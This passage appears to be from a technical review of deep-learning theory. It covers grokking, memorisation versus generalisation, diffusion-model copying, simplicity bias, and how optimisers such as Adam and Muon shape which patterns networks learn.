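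Harder patterns can still be learned partly because they begin to form early. In modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had begun to grow well before test accuracy rose, so it need not start from nothing once the margins are large. An early simple rule also does little to hold back other patterns if it covers few examples. In division modulo 97, the zero rule answers about 1% of the questions and does not reduce the gradient from the rest.

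Weight decay may explain more, because it limits the margins, which keeps some gradient available for further learning, and lets a general rule displace stored answers that need larger weights. A shortcut such as a straight boundary or a digit detector is learned quickly and probably also needs only small weights. That would explain why weight decay helps in grokking but did not restore the curved boundary between the crescents. The simulation by Varma and colleagues is consistent with this, since the slow solution never grew unless it needed smaller weights than the fast one. But this explanation combines separate experiments, and a direct test would have to compare the weights needed for a shortcut and for a harder pattern on the same task.

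Starvation does occur in grokking tasks, because the rounding that Prieto and colleagues identified can reduce the pull to exactly zero. However, a method related to their altered updates did not help with the digits and vehicles. Yunis treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and removed from each update any overlap with the directions found in earlier rounds, but the network still ignored the vehicles.

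## Whether learning speeds predict which comes first, memorising or generalising

If learning speeds decide whether a network memorises or generalises first, researchers should be able to measure the two speeds separately and predict the order. Most work on this explanation has inferred the speeds from the same accuracy curves that the speeds are meant to explain. Song and Ye found that small transformers generalise on modular division without delay, while larger ones memorise first. They tried to predict the network size at which the order changes.

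### Memorising time and generalising time

An obvious guess is that grokking begins once a network is large enough to store its training set. A label drawn at random from V possibilities takes log₂ V bits to store, so n labels take

K = n × log₂ V

Half the table for division modulo 97 contains 4,656 examples. The vocabulary size V is 99, because the vocabulary also includes symbols for division and equals, so memorising the labels requires K, about 30,900 bits. Song and Ye trained their transformers on random labels and found that they could store about 0.785 bits per weight. About 39,000 weights should therefore be enough to memorise the training set, but networks well above that size still generalised without delay.

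Song and Ye then compared how long networks take to memorise and to generalise. The memorising time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random data with the same information content as the division training set. The generalising time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on the hidden half of the division table. They measured both for the ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, at many network widths, with ten random seeds each. Larger networks were faster at both, but memorising time fell more steeply with size, and memorising was faster than generalising only above a certain size.

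Song and Ye counted a network size as grokking consistently only if it fitted the training data before generalising in all ten runs. Across the ten moduli, the smallest such size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the two times crossed. The crossing size was typically about 48% too large, but it was still a better predictor than the modulus or the network's storage capacity. Adding the modulus did not detectably improve the prediction.

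This supports the idea of a competition between speeds, but here the order of the patterns depends on the size of the network. In Davies and colleagues' three-pattern model, the overfitting pattern always comes before the slow-generalising one.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the generalising time (measured at 99% accuracy) and the delay (measured at 98%) both come from the same test-accuracy curve. The random data may also be a poor match for division, because random strings of symbols could be easier or harder to fit than division questions with the same number of bits.

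### A predicted limit on grokking

Song and Ye fitted a formula to each time, where p is the modulus and P the number of weights:

generalising time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

memorising time = 2.94 × exp(15.5 × f), with f = K / (0.785 × P)

Here f is the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. For division modulo 97, the formulas give these times in epochs:

| Weights | Memorising time | Generalising time | Predicted to come first |
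|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,300 | 290 | Generalising |
| 200,000 | 62 | 130 | Memorising |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 22 | Memorising |
| 10,000,000 | 3.1 | 1.7 | Generalising |

The memorising and generalising times cross at about 147,000 weights and again between 5 and 6 million. As the modulus grows, these two sizes move closer together and meet at a modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). Beyond that, the formulas predict that no network of any size will grok consistently. For example, for modulus 197 and a million weights, they give 54 epochs for memorising and 16 for generalising.

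Song and Ye tested this on moduli up to 199. Consistent grokking became rarer as the modulus grew, and at 193, 197 and 199 it did not occur at any network size they tried. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted it at 197 in networks with about 810,000 weights or more. But they found five exceptions above modulus 168: three network sizes at 173, one at 181 and one at 191.

The formulas also predict that grokking can return at 197 if the network trains on a smaller share of the table, because it then has less to memorise. It did return when the share fell from 50% to 40%, 30% or 25%. This is weak evidence for the speed view in particular, since Power and colleagues had already shown that less data delays generalisation, and other explanations also predict this delay.

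The limit of 168 depends heavily on the shape of the formulas. As the network grows, the memorising formula never gives less than 2.94 epochs, while the generalising formula approaches zero, so the formulas will always predict that very large networks generalise first. The predicted limit also lies where the labels fill about 7% of the network's capacity, but Song and Ye fitted the formulas only to cases where they fill at least 22%. When they measured both times directly for six moduli from 173 to 197, the average times still crossed in every case.

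Networks that do not grok consistently can still show a delay. At modulus 197, one network size memorised one or two epochs before generalising in eight of ten runs. If each run had a 90% chance of a delay, the chance of seeing one in every run would be 35% with ten runs and 59% with five. The boundary therefore depends partly on the number of runs.

Predictions were less accurate in other training settings. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could identify both the predicted and the observed size in only 19 of 42 cases. With a weight decay of 0.3 or less, the predicted size was typically 2.5 to 4.6 times too large. Adding the predicted size to a prediction based on the modulus and weight decay alone also did not detectably improve that prediction. Experiments with different depths and starting weights produced too few usable cases. Song and Ye conclude that each training setting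 needs its own calibration.

Part of the error could come from dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training. Song and Ye left it on when measuring training accuracy but turned it off when measuring test accuracy. With dropout off for both, memorising times were 2 to 14 times shorter. For modulus 97, memorising 4.6 times faster would lower the size predicted by the formulas from 147,000 to 100,000 weights, a drop as large as the typical error. But the observed size would probably fall too, because it depends on training accuracy measured in the same way.

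The main limitation, which Song and Ye acknowledge, is that the network can memorise division answers while it is learning to divide, so the generalising time includes any speed-up or delay that memorising causes.

### Memorising and rule learning in the same network

So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, measured both processes in one network. Their main task comes from a method for aligning DNA sequences, called Needleman–Wunsch. The network receives two strings of five letters and has to fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores. Each inner cell holds the largest of three values:

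- the score diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they do not
- the score above, minus 5
- the score to the left, minus 5

The corner cell holds 0 and the cells next to it hold −5. If the first two letters match, the first inner cell is the largest of 5, −10 and −10, which is 5. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

So and colleagues attached four random bits to the end of each training answer and kept them fixed throughout training. No rule predicts these bits, so the network has to memorise them for each example. Accuracy on these bits shows how much the network has memorised, and accuracy on new tables shows how well it has learned the rule.

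With few training examples, the network learned the tables and the suffixes at about the same rate, and accuracy on new tables stayed low. With more examples, it fitted the tables before the suffixes, even though a table is much longer than four bits. As the network began to generalise, the accuracies roughly followed

training accuracy on tables ≈ accuracy on new tables + accuracy on suffixes

If the network got 20% of new tables and 15% of suffixes right, for instance, it would get about 35% of its training tables right. This suggests that the network was learning the rule and memorising examples at the same time, and both helped it fit the training set. But the relation held only early in training, and learning the suffixes may not be as hard as memorising the tables, so the relation does not show exactly how the network handled each example.

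Adding examples could also make networks fit the whole training set faster. This happened at the data set sizes where networks were just becoming able to generalise, presumably because even a partial rule reduces what they have to memorise. This speed-up is hard to explain with any model in which rule learning and memorising run independently.

### Why more data can slow generalisation

Varma and colleagues' critical data set size is the amount of data a network needs before training favours the rule, whereas So and colleagues looked for the amount that makes learning the rule fastest. On the alignment task, networks reached high accuracy on new tables in the fewest weight updates when the data set was of intermediate size, and needed more updates when it was larger. Learning to multiply three-digit numbers instead became faster with more data and then levelled off.

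To find out why tasks differ, they used elementary cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Under Rule 150, it becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Rule 110 is less symmetrical, and a cell becomes 1 for five of the eight possible combinations.

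A network can start to improve before it knows the full rule if some of the inputs are informative by themselves. So and colleagues measured this as

G_k = 1 − (bits of uncertainty left after seeing the best k of the three cells)

| Rule | G₀ | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.75 | 1 | Faster with more data, then level |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Slower with large data sets |
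| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rarely generalised within the limit |

For Rule 110, G₀ is above zero because the answer is 1 more often than 0. For Rule 90, no single cell helps predict the answer, at least when all rows are equally likely. But in a small random sample, a neighbour will match the answer slightly more or less than half the time by chance. The typical imbalance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so copying or inverting one neighbour, whichever works better, gives the right answer for about 51% of 2,000 examples and 50.2% of 50,000. So and colleagues propose that these chance regularities help a network begin to learn the rule, and that larger data sets slow learning by weakening them.

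They tested the idea by training networks on Rule 90 with rows containing 13 to 15 ones, which makes single cells informative. With large data sets, these networks needed substantially fewer updates to generalise to ordinary rows. They also compared two sets of 2,000 examples that had the same answers but different starting rows. On average, networks took longer to fit the set in which no single cell predicted the first step.

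Both tests support the proposal, but the changes to the rows also altered other properties of the data. The second test measured only how fast networks fitted the training set. In the alignment task, where So and colleagues first saw the slowdown, they have not measured chance regularities, and they cannot yet predict which tasks will show the slowdown.

The slowdown also depends on counting weight updates. Measured in epochs, larger data sets still needed fewer passes, because each pass contains more updates.

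### Diffusion models generalise first

Diffusion models generalise before they memorise, the reverse of the usual order in grokking. These models generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and have the network predict the noise. A network that did this perfectly for its training set could generate only copies of the training images.

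In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained networks with about 500 million weights on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. At first, loss fell on both training images and new ones. Later the two losses separated, and the networks began to produce copies. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of generated images for the largest set and 100% for the smaller sets. When the researchers stopped training on the largest set as the losses separated, the network produced no copies, and its image quality was the best it reached.

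In a second experiment, two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Early in training, they generated nearly identical images from the same starting noise, which they could not have done by copying faces from their own sets. Later, their images differed, and each network's images resembled the faces it had trained on.

The number of training steps before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of training images. With a fixed batch size, copying therefore begins after each image has appeared about the same number of times, whatever the size of the training set. Favero and colleagues found the same relation in a model that generates text. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found the relation independently. These measurements show that diffusion models generalise before they memorise,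 contrary to what Kataria suggests in passing.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the order to the way diffusion models use their data. During training, each image appears many times with different noise. In a lazily trained network, the time needed to learn a pattern of strength λ is roughly

time ∝ nm / (dλ)

where n is the number of images, m the number of noisy versions of each, and d the number of values in an image. For broad features of the data, λ is proportional to nm/d, so the learning time doesn't depend on n. For patterns specific to single images, λ is proportional only to m, which makes the learning time proportional to n/d. Doubling the number of images therefore doubles the time before the network memorises them, while the time it needs to generalise stays the same.

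With only one noisy version per image, the second group of patterns disappears and the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning, so the formula gives no reason to expect image classifiers to generalise first too. Urfin and colleagues also found both groups in networks whose features did change. Penalising the second group suppressed memorising in those networks, which supports the view that these slow patterns cause it.

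The speed view is consistent with either memorising or generalising coming first, so observing which comes first is a weak test of it. The relation between memorising time and the number of images is a better test, because theory predicts it and experiments could have contradicted it.

### How much the timing varies between runs

For grokking, Kataria varied four training settings at once. The study planned 384 combinations of task and settings and fitted a formula to the 297 runs that generalised within 150,000 steps:

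steps to generalise ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

Here H is the width of the network, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time, or 82% if the settings can also modify each other's effects. When Kataria left out all runs with one value of a setting and predicted them from the rest, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. That is fairly accurate for delays that ranged from 100 to over 100,000 steps, but this accuracy does not show whether the delays differed because networks learned the rule faster or because they memorised more slowly.

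The time shortened with more data. This need not conflict with So and colleagues' slowdown, because Kataria used the whole training set for every update. Each step was therefore also an epoch, and So and colleagues also found that larger sets need fewer epochs.

Kataria ran nearly every combination once. In ten combinations repeated with five seeds, the standard deviation was typically 8% of the average time. Kataria gives 18% as the maximum, but the paper's results include one combination at 68% (a standard deviation of 238 steps and an average of 350). *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) found that a rate constant used to predict the delay varied by 32% across 13 seeds, and that seeds mattered far more than the choice of fitting method.

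Two runs from the same seed can differ in whether they generalise. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* trained 300 networks on addition modulo 10, then repeated the runs with a different number of CPU threads, which changes only the order in which numbers are added and so how they are rounded. In 49 of the 300 pairs, only one of the two runs generalised, but the totals were similar, with 74 networks generalising in the first set and 81 in the second. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, again with almost no change in the total. In networks this small, learning speeds may predict how often networks generalise without predicting whether a particular run will.

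### Measuring the speed of generalising by itself

To test whether speed determines which comes first, researchers need a measure of generalising speed that memorising does not affect. They could train the network on new examples at every step, as Barak and colleagues did with parity, so that it has nothing to memorise. The table for division modulo 97 is too small for this, but the alignment task, with more than a million possible inputs, is large enough. However, if So and colleagues are right about chance regularities, a network may learn the rule faster from a small fixed sample than from a constant supply of new examples. The speed measured on new examples would then underestimate how fast the network generalises from the small sample.

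An alternative is to change one speed and check that the other stays the same. Rows with 13 to 15 ones make Rule 90 easier to learn, and a random suffix could show whether they also affect how fast networks memorise. If they do not, the speed view predicts that networks trained on these rows would need to be larger to memorise first.

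## What decides whether a network learns the harder pattern

A network may learn a shortcut or a harder, more reliable pattern. Researchers have changed which one it learns by varying the data, the network's architecture or the optimiser, which is the procedure that turns the slopes of the loss into weight updates. But no architecture or optimiser favours the harder pattern on every task.

### The cost of a rule and its errors

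Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the role of the data by treating learning as compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of a data set to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a rule that predicts the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. For N training examples, this costs

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label

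A label to which the rule gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time costs on average

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per label

Suppose the shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and a perfect rule, which needs no corrections, takes 200. The sender could also transmit every label directly, using one bit per label if the two labels are equally common.

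| Training examples | Every label stored | Shortcut | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 15 bits | 200 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 57 bits | 200 bits |
| 405 | 405 bits | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 479 bits | 200 bits |

Storing the labels takes the fewest bits for up to 18 examples, and the shortcut then takes the fewest until about 405. Beyond that, the rule takes the fewest, because its savings of 0.469 bits per example outweigh its extra 190 bits. If the shortcut were right 99% of the time, the rule would save only 0.081 bits per example and would need about 2,350 examples to make up the difference. If the shortcut were always right, the rule would never make it up. In gradient starvation, learning the harder pattern also depends on exceptions to the shortcut, but they determine how long a network has to train rather than how many examples it needs.

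The same reasoning can count against a reliable rule. A more complex pattern, such as one that identifies where each photograph was taken, may fit the training labels better but fail on photographs from other places. With enough data, the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. The theory therefore predicts that a network relies on the reliable rule only within a range of data set sizes, and that above this range, more data of the same kind makes the network less reliable elsewhere.

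### Predicting when networks switch

To test this, Marty and colleagues needed to know how many bits it takes to describe a pattern. They trained networks on growing numbers of examples and used each network to predict the labels of the next examples. The loss starts high and levels off, and the total excess above the final level gives the estimate:

bits for the rule ≈ Σ (loss on example i after training on the earlier ones − final loss)

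If each of the first 100 examples takes 0.5 bits more than the final level and later ones take no extra bits, the rule takes 50 bits. By this measure, a pattern is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The researchers measured each feature separately by shuffling the others so that they no longer predicted the label.

The images showed handwritten digits in red or green, and the label depended on whether the digit was 5 or more. In one experiment, the digit always predicted the label, while colour predicted it 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more.

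In another experiment, the digit predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, and colour alone predicted nothing. A column of pixels at the edge of the image held one of 100 random patterns, which indicated whether red meant a high or a low digit. A network that had memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to get every label right. As the training set grew, networks first came to rely on the digit and then switched to using the memorised patterns with colour.

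Marty and colleagues repeated these experiments with different amounts of noise and different numbers of pixel patterns. Across these settings, the predicted and observed amounts of training data at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. When colour was less predictive, networks switched to the digit with less data. When there were more pixel patterns to memorise, they kept relying on the digit up to larger amounts of data. The theory predicts sudden switches because each of its candidate solutions uses only one kind of feature. Real networks can mix different kinds, so they switched gradually.

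This is good evidence that the trade-off predicts what one kind of network learns. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers, and trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The bit counts come from training the same kind of network, so they depend on the architecture as well as the data. Another network might need more examples to learn the digits, and the digit rule would then require more bits. The theory covers the solution a network ends up with, but not the order in which patterns appear during training.

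### Transformers and plain networks on noisy parity

According to the compression account, more data should eventually favour a harder pattern that predicts the labels better. Paren (2026) found in *Sometimes less is more* that more data can have the opposite effect on transformers when training time is limited.

Paren compared transformers with plain networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Each feature was a string of d bits, and its value depended on whether a hidden half of those bits contained an odd number of ones. The length d set the feature's availability. Longer strings are harder to learn because they have more possible hidden halves (70 for 8 bits and 12,870 for 16). Paren set predictivity by making the feature disagree with the label in a chosen share of the examples.

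With 8,000 noise-free examples, both architectures reliably learned strings of up to 16 bits, although there are 65,536 possible inputs of that length. With 80,000 examples, the plain networks learned strings of up to 22 bits, but the transformers got worse. The table shows the transformers' accuracy on 18-bit strings. Every run in the first two columns of results had up to 10,000 weight updates, while in the last two the limit grew with the data set, so each example appeared about 320 times.

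| Training examples | Training accuracy, fixed limit | Test accuracy, fixed limit | Training accuracy, growing limit | Test accuracy, growing limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With the fixed limit, transformers memorised the smallest set and learned almost nothing from the largest. With more updates, they learned the largest set perfectly. The two limits are the same at 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row shows how much the averages vary between sets of runs. These results don't contradict the compression account, which assumes that training has run to completion.

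Paren argues that more varied data slow transformers down even when the limit grows. On strings of 22 bits, the transformers reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000, but their test accuracy rose from 59.7% with the smaller set to 70.2% with the larger one. A smaller set is also easier to memorise, so training accuracy is a poor measure of how fast a network learns the rule.

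The results for 12 bits are better evidence. Transformers reached 100% test accuracy after training on 8,000 fixed examples, but stayed at 50% when Paren drew new examples at every update. There are only 4,096 strings of that length, so 10,000 updates with 256 examples each would show the network every string about 625 times. A lack of repetition therefore cannot explain the failure. One remaining difference is that a fixed sample contains some strings several times and others not at all. In earlier work, So and colleagues proposed that chance regularities in small samples help networks begin to learn a rule. Paren also cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who likewise attribute faster learning to the biases of small samples.

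In Paren, lowering a feature's predictivity reduced the transformers' accuracy less than that of the plain networks, which often fitted the noise. The transformers lost more accuracy than the plain networks when the strings were longer. Paren attributes both results to the transformers' stronger simplicity bias, which makes them less likely to memorise noise but also less able to learn complex patterns.

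In one test, five easy features each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, and a harder feature always did. A majority vote of the easy features gives the right label for 68% of examples. When trained on 8,000 examples, both plain networks and transformers fitted the training set but usually failed to use the harder feature once it had 10 or more bits. With new examples at every update, the plain networks improved, but the transformers often got worse. With only two features, the architectures differed much less, and both learned to use the better feature when given 80,000 examples or more.

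The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. At the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many weights. They also used a lower learning rate, along with weight decay and dropout, which the plain networks didn't use. Both can discourage fitting noise, so they may explain some of the transformers' resistance to it. Having too few weights is unlikely to explain why the transformers did poorly on long strings, though. With new examples at every update, a plain network with 2,000 weights learned 18-bit strings, while a transformer with 40,000 weights struggled with 8-bit strings. Hermann and colleagues' experiments on depth and nonlinearity changed fewer things at once, so they are clearer evidence that architecture affects which feature a network uses.

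### Why Adam can learn more than gradient descent

With gradient descent, a weight with a slope of 1 moves 100 times as far as one with a slope of 0.01. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent slopes, which makes the two steps about equal. A pattern that produces only small slopes can therefore develop much faster with Adam than with gradient descent.

Vasudeva and colleagues found that their networks learned more about vehicles with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent. They also prove a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. In their data, one class is a cluster of points on the left, and the other is two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. With gradient descent, every unit learns to respond only to horizontal position, and the boundary between the classes is a straight line. With sign descent, which is Adam without its averaging over past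 steps, some units also respond to vertical position, and the boundary bends closer to the best possible one.

In this proof, the second layer is fixed and each example's influence on training stays constant however confident the network becomes. The straight boundary therefore cannot come from gradient starvation, which requires that influence to fade. An optimiser can favour the simpler pattern even when learning it doesn't remove the training signal for the harder one.

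In simulations with such clusters, Adam's advantage in test accuracy was only about 0.3 percentage points. It was much larger when a shortcut failed at test time. Vasudeva and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish the digit 0 from 1 and 2, with a red patch on one class and a green patch on the other. When they swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was 86% for Adam and 66.6% for stochastic gradient descent. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent gave the same answers as a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, and the one trained with Adam did so on 84%. The researchers caution that a preference for simple features can help on data like the training set, so richer features are not always better.

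### Muon and patterns learned in parallel

Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. Any update to a matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength, and Muon makes all these strengths roughly equal. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified version without momentum in linear networks with two layers. If a link between input and output has a final strength of s, its strength at time t is

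u(t) = t² until it reaches s, and s from then on

Every link grows at the same rate, so the weakest is complete first. A link with s = 1 is complete at time 1, and one with s = 0.1 is complete at time 0.32. With gradient descent, the strongest link is complete first instead.

Whether this helps depends on which pattern is stronger in the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position also indicated the digit. At the standard brightness, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape, while those trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The researchers then made the pixel brighter, and so more available. When tested on images without the pixel, stochastic gradient descent's networks were more accurate if the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon's were more accurate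 if it had been bright.

Learning everything at once can also remove the advantage that a general rule has over separate solutions. In another experiment, a linear network had seven outputs and seven sources of input, each source with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4. It trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. Stochastic gradient descent found a solution that also worked for the other 35. Simplified Muon fitted the 14 equally well but did poorly on the rest.

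A route shared by all the combinations receives a training signal from each of them, so with gradient descent it grows faster than routes that serve only one combination. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by equalising the growth rates.

A small transformer showed a similar difference. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with stochastic gradient descent, it was almost as good at steps of −2, which it had never seen, as at steps of 2. After training with Muon, it learned the steps in the training data but did poorly on steps of −2.

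### How small batches can restore the order

In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show that noise can make Muon learn stronger patterns first again. The slope computed from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the slope for the whole training set. In the simplest case, Muon keeps only the sign of the slope along each direction. Suppose two directions have true slopes of 0.1 and 0.2. Without noise, both signs are always +1, so Muon moves equally fast along both directions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the signs are often wrong and average only 0.08 and 0.16. Muon then moves twice as fast along the direction with the larger slope, as gradient descent would.

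For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, Jacobs and Burkholz derive

growth rate of u ∝ √u × (s − u)

Gradient descent has a factor of u in place of √u. When u is 0.0001, √u is 0.01, so with √u, a link that starts near zero spends much less time growing slowly. Noise restores the order in which the patterns are learned, but the delays between them are shorter than with gradient descent, though they lengthen in deeper networks. In simulations, real batches separated the patterns more clearly than the theory predicts, possibly because the theory assumes equal noise in every direction.

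The order also affected which solution a network found. A 20-layer linear network was trained to learn a rule in which only the first five coefficients were non-zero. Sign descent on the whole training set reached a low training loss with a solution that used many of the other coefficients. With small batches, or with noise added to the full-batch gradient, sign descent recovered the true rule.

The evidence from larger networks is indirect because it doesn't show which patterns the networks learned or in what order. Smaller batches led to a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions a weight matrix uses. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate increased too. In an image transformer, the effective rank of one part of the attention mechanism rose by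 about 42% over the range of batch sizes tested.

Small batches also did not prevent the failures that Dragutinović and colleagues found. Their digit experiment used batches of 64 images, and their experiment with seven sources used batches containing one example of each trained combination. Noise from small batches can restore the order in which networks learn patterns, but evidently it doesn't always.

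### One network with many optimisers

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, compared optimisers on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using the same data, starting weights and batch order for each optimiser. They chose a separate learning rate for each one, and each result in the table is an average of three runs.

| Task | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Muon |
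|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten signs | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority of 17 signs, when a shortcut disagrees | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Rarest of three rules | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Rarest rule, with background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| Hardest examples among irrelevant inputs | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| The same examples, with irrelevant weights frozen | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |

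In the parity task, the network received the signs with added noise, and no shortcut was available. All the optimisers exceeded 97% accuracy with up to eight signs and stayed close to chance with 13 or more, although the best possible classifier would have exceeded 90% even with 20. They differed most at ten and eleven signs, where stochastic gradient descent did best. Paren had avoided that optimiser because of its reputation for learning parity poorly. Muon's best results came at the lowest learning rate Zhang and Liu tried, so a lower one might have narrowed its gap with stochastic gradient descent.

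In the second task, the shortcut matched the majority of 17 other signs in 90% of training examples, and networks trained with Muon relied on it most. But they also did best on the rarest of three rules, which applied to 10% of the examples. Zhang and Liu then froze the first-layer weights attached to background noise at their starting values, so the networks still received the noise but couldn't adjust those weights to fit it. Accuracy on the rare rule rose for every optimiser and Muon's lead disappeared, so that lead had depended on whether the networks could adapt to the noise.

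The last two rows come from a task with 3,124 input values, of which 3,044 were irrelevant. For half of the examples, the label depended on a relation between four signs and could not be determined from the simpler relations in the data. Zhang and Liu tried 20 optimiser settings, and accuracy on these examples stayed between 49.9% and 50.5%. It rose to around 70% when they froze the weights attached to the irrelevant inputs. Blanking out those inputs only after training made no difference, so the problem arose during training. One possible reason is that fitting the noise leaves too little training signal for the network to learn the harder relation.

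Freezing also reduced the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250, and Zhang and Liu did not compare this with freezing an equal number of other weights. Part of the improvement could therefore come from having fewer trainable weights, regardless of which ones were frozen. Irrelevant inputs and shortcuts are also not the only obstacle. In another task, removing them altogether left accuracy on the hardest examples between 50% and 53%.

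### Factors that change together

Researchers have varied predictivity, complexity and the optimiser while keeping the network the same. The number of examples is harder to vary by itself. If the number of updates is fixed, the network makes fewer passes through a larger data set, and if the number of passes is fixed, it receives more updates. Marty and colleagues instead stopped each run when it no longer improved, so networks with more examples could also have received more training. Optimisers are also hard to vary by themselves, because a fair comparison needs a different learning rate for each, and the learning rate can affect what a network learns.

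None of these studies tests several architectures with several optimisers on a task with known patterns. Paren used only Adam and AdamW, and Zhang and Liu used only networks with one hidden layer for their tasks with known rules. Zhang and Liu also trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with nine optimiser settings. Replacing Muon with stochastic gradient descent in the final classifier lowered test accuracy from 86.7% to 86.0% in the smaller network, but raised it from 92.8% to 93.5% in the larger one. The effect of an optimiser may therefore depend on the architecture, but each figure comes from a single run, and Zhang and Liu did not measure which features the networks used.

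## Whether the explanations hold beyond specially built experiments

Most of the evidence comes from experiments designed to make delayed generalisation or a second descent in test error easy to see. These experiments used arithmetic tables, random wrong labels, enlarged starting weights or thousands of extra epochs. Researchers still disagree about whether double descent and grokking have the same cause, and whether patterns compete in the same way when a network trains on ordinary data with ordinary settings.

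### The case for one cause, and where it breaks down

The main argument for a shared cause comes from Davies and colleagues' model, in which one formula produces both curves. Experiments that changed how fast different layers learn are consistent with the model. Heckel and Yilmaz removed a second descent by making lower layers learn faster relative to upper ones, and Liu and colleagues (2022) made generalisation happen earlier in the same way.

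Weight decay fits less well, because it can prevent the late improvement in double descent but usually makes grokking happen earlier. Both results make sense if weight decay favours whichever pattern needs smaller weights, which is the one learned quickly in Pezeshki and colleagues' linear model and the general rule learned slowly in modular arithmetic.

In grokking, the general rule gives the right label for every training example, so weight decay can remove the memorised answers without raising the training loss. When some labels are wrong, no general rule fits them, so a network with perfect training accuracy has to keep the memorised answers for those examples, as Kubo and colleagues' network did.

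Double descent and grokking may therefore share a cause in the loose sense that some patterns develop faster than others, but the process that finally lowers the test error seems to differ between the two.

### Training recipes that damage the representation

Some examples may also be by-products of unusual training settings. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing each network's last layer with a probe trained on the same data, using strong weight decay to discourage the probe from memorising. They also tracked the critical dimension, which rises when classes become harder to separate. The table lists their four warning signs and the cases where they reported them.

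| Warning sign | Evidence for it | Handwritten digits | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last layer overfits | The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger for the network than for the probe | Yes | Not reported |
| The representation gets worse | Probe accuracy falls and the critical dimension rises | Yes | In part |
| The last layer underperforms | The probe is much more accurate than the network | Not reported | Yes |
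| A false signal dominates | Similarities between representations match the wrong labels better than the true ones | Not reported | Yes |

The digit example comes from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's grokking experiment. Chou and colleagues multiplied the starting weights of a three-layer network by six and trained it on 1,000 images for 200,000 epochs. Test accuracy rose late, but only to about 80%. Chou and colleagues point out that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, gets close to 98% on these digits. However, such accuracy normally comes from training on the full set of 60,000 images.

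Before the late rise, the probe became less accurate and the critical dimension went up, so training was making the representation worse. In modular addition, the critical dimension fell from the start. Two networks can have similar accuracy curves while their representations change in opposite directions. The result also counts against a strict lazy-to-rich account, because a network that kept its starting features would not have lost accuracy on the probe.

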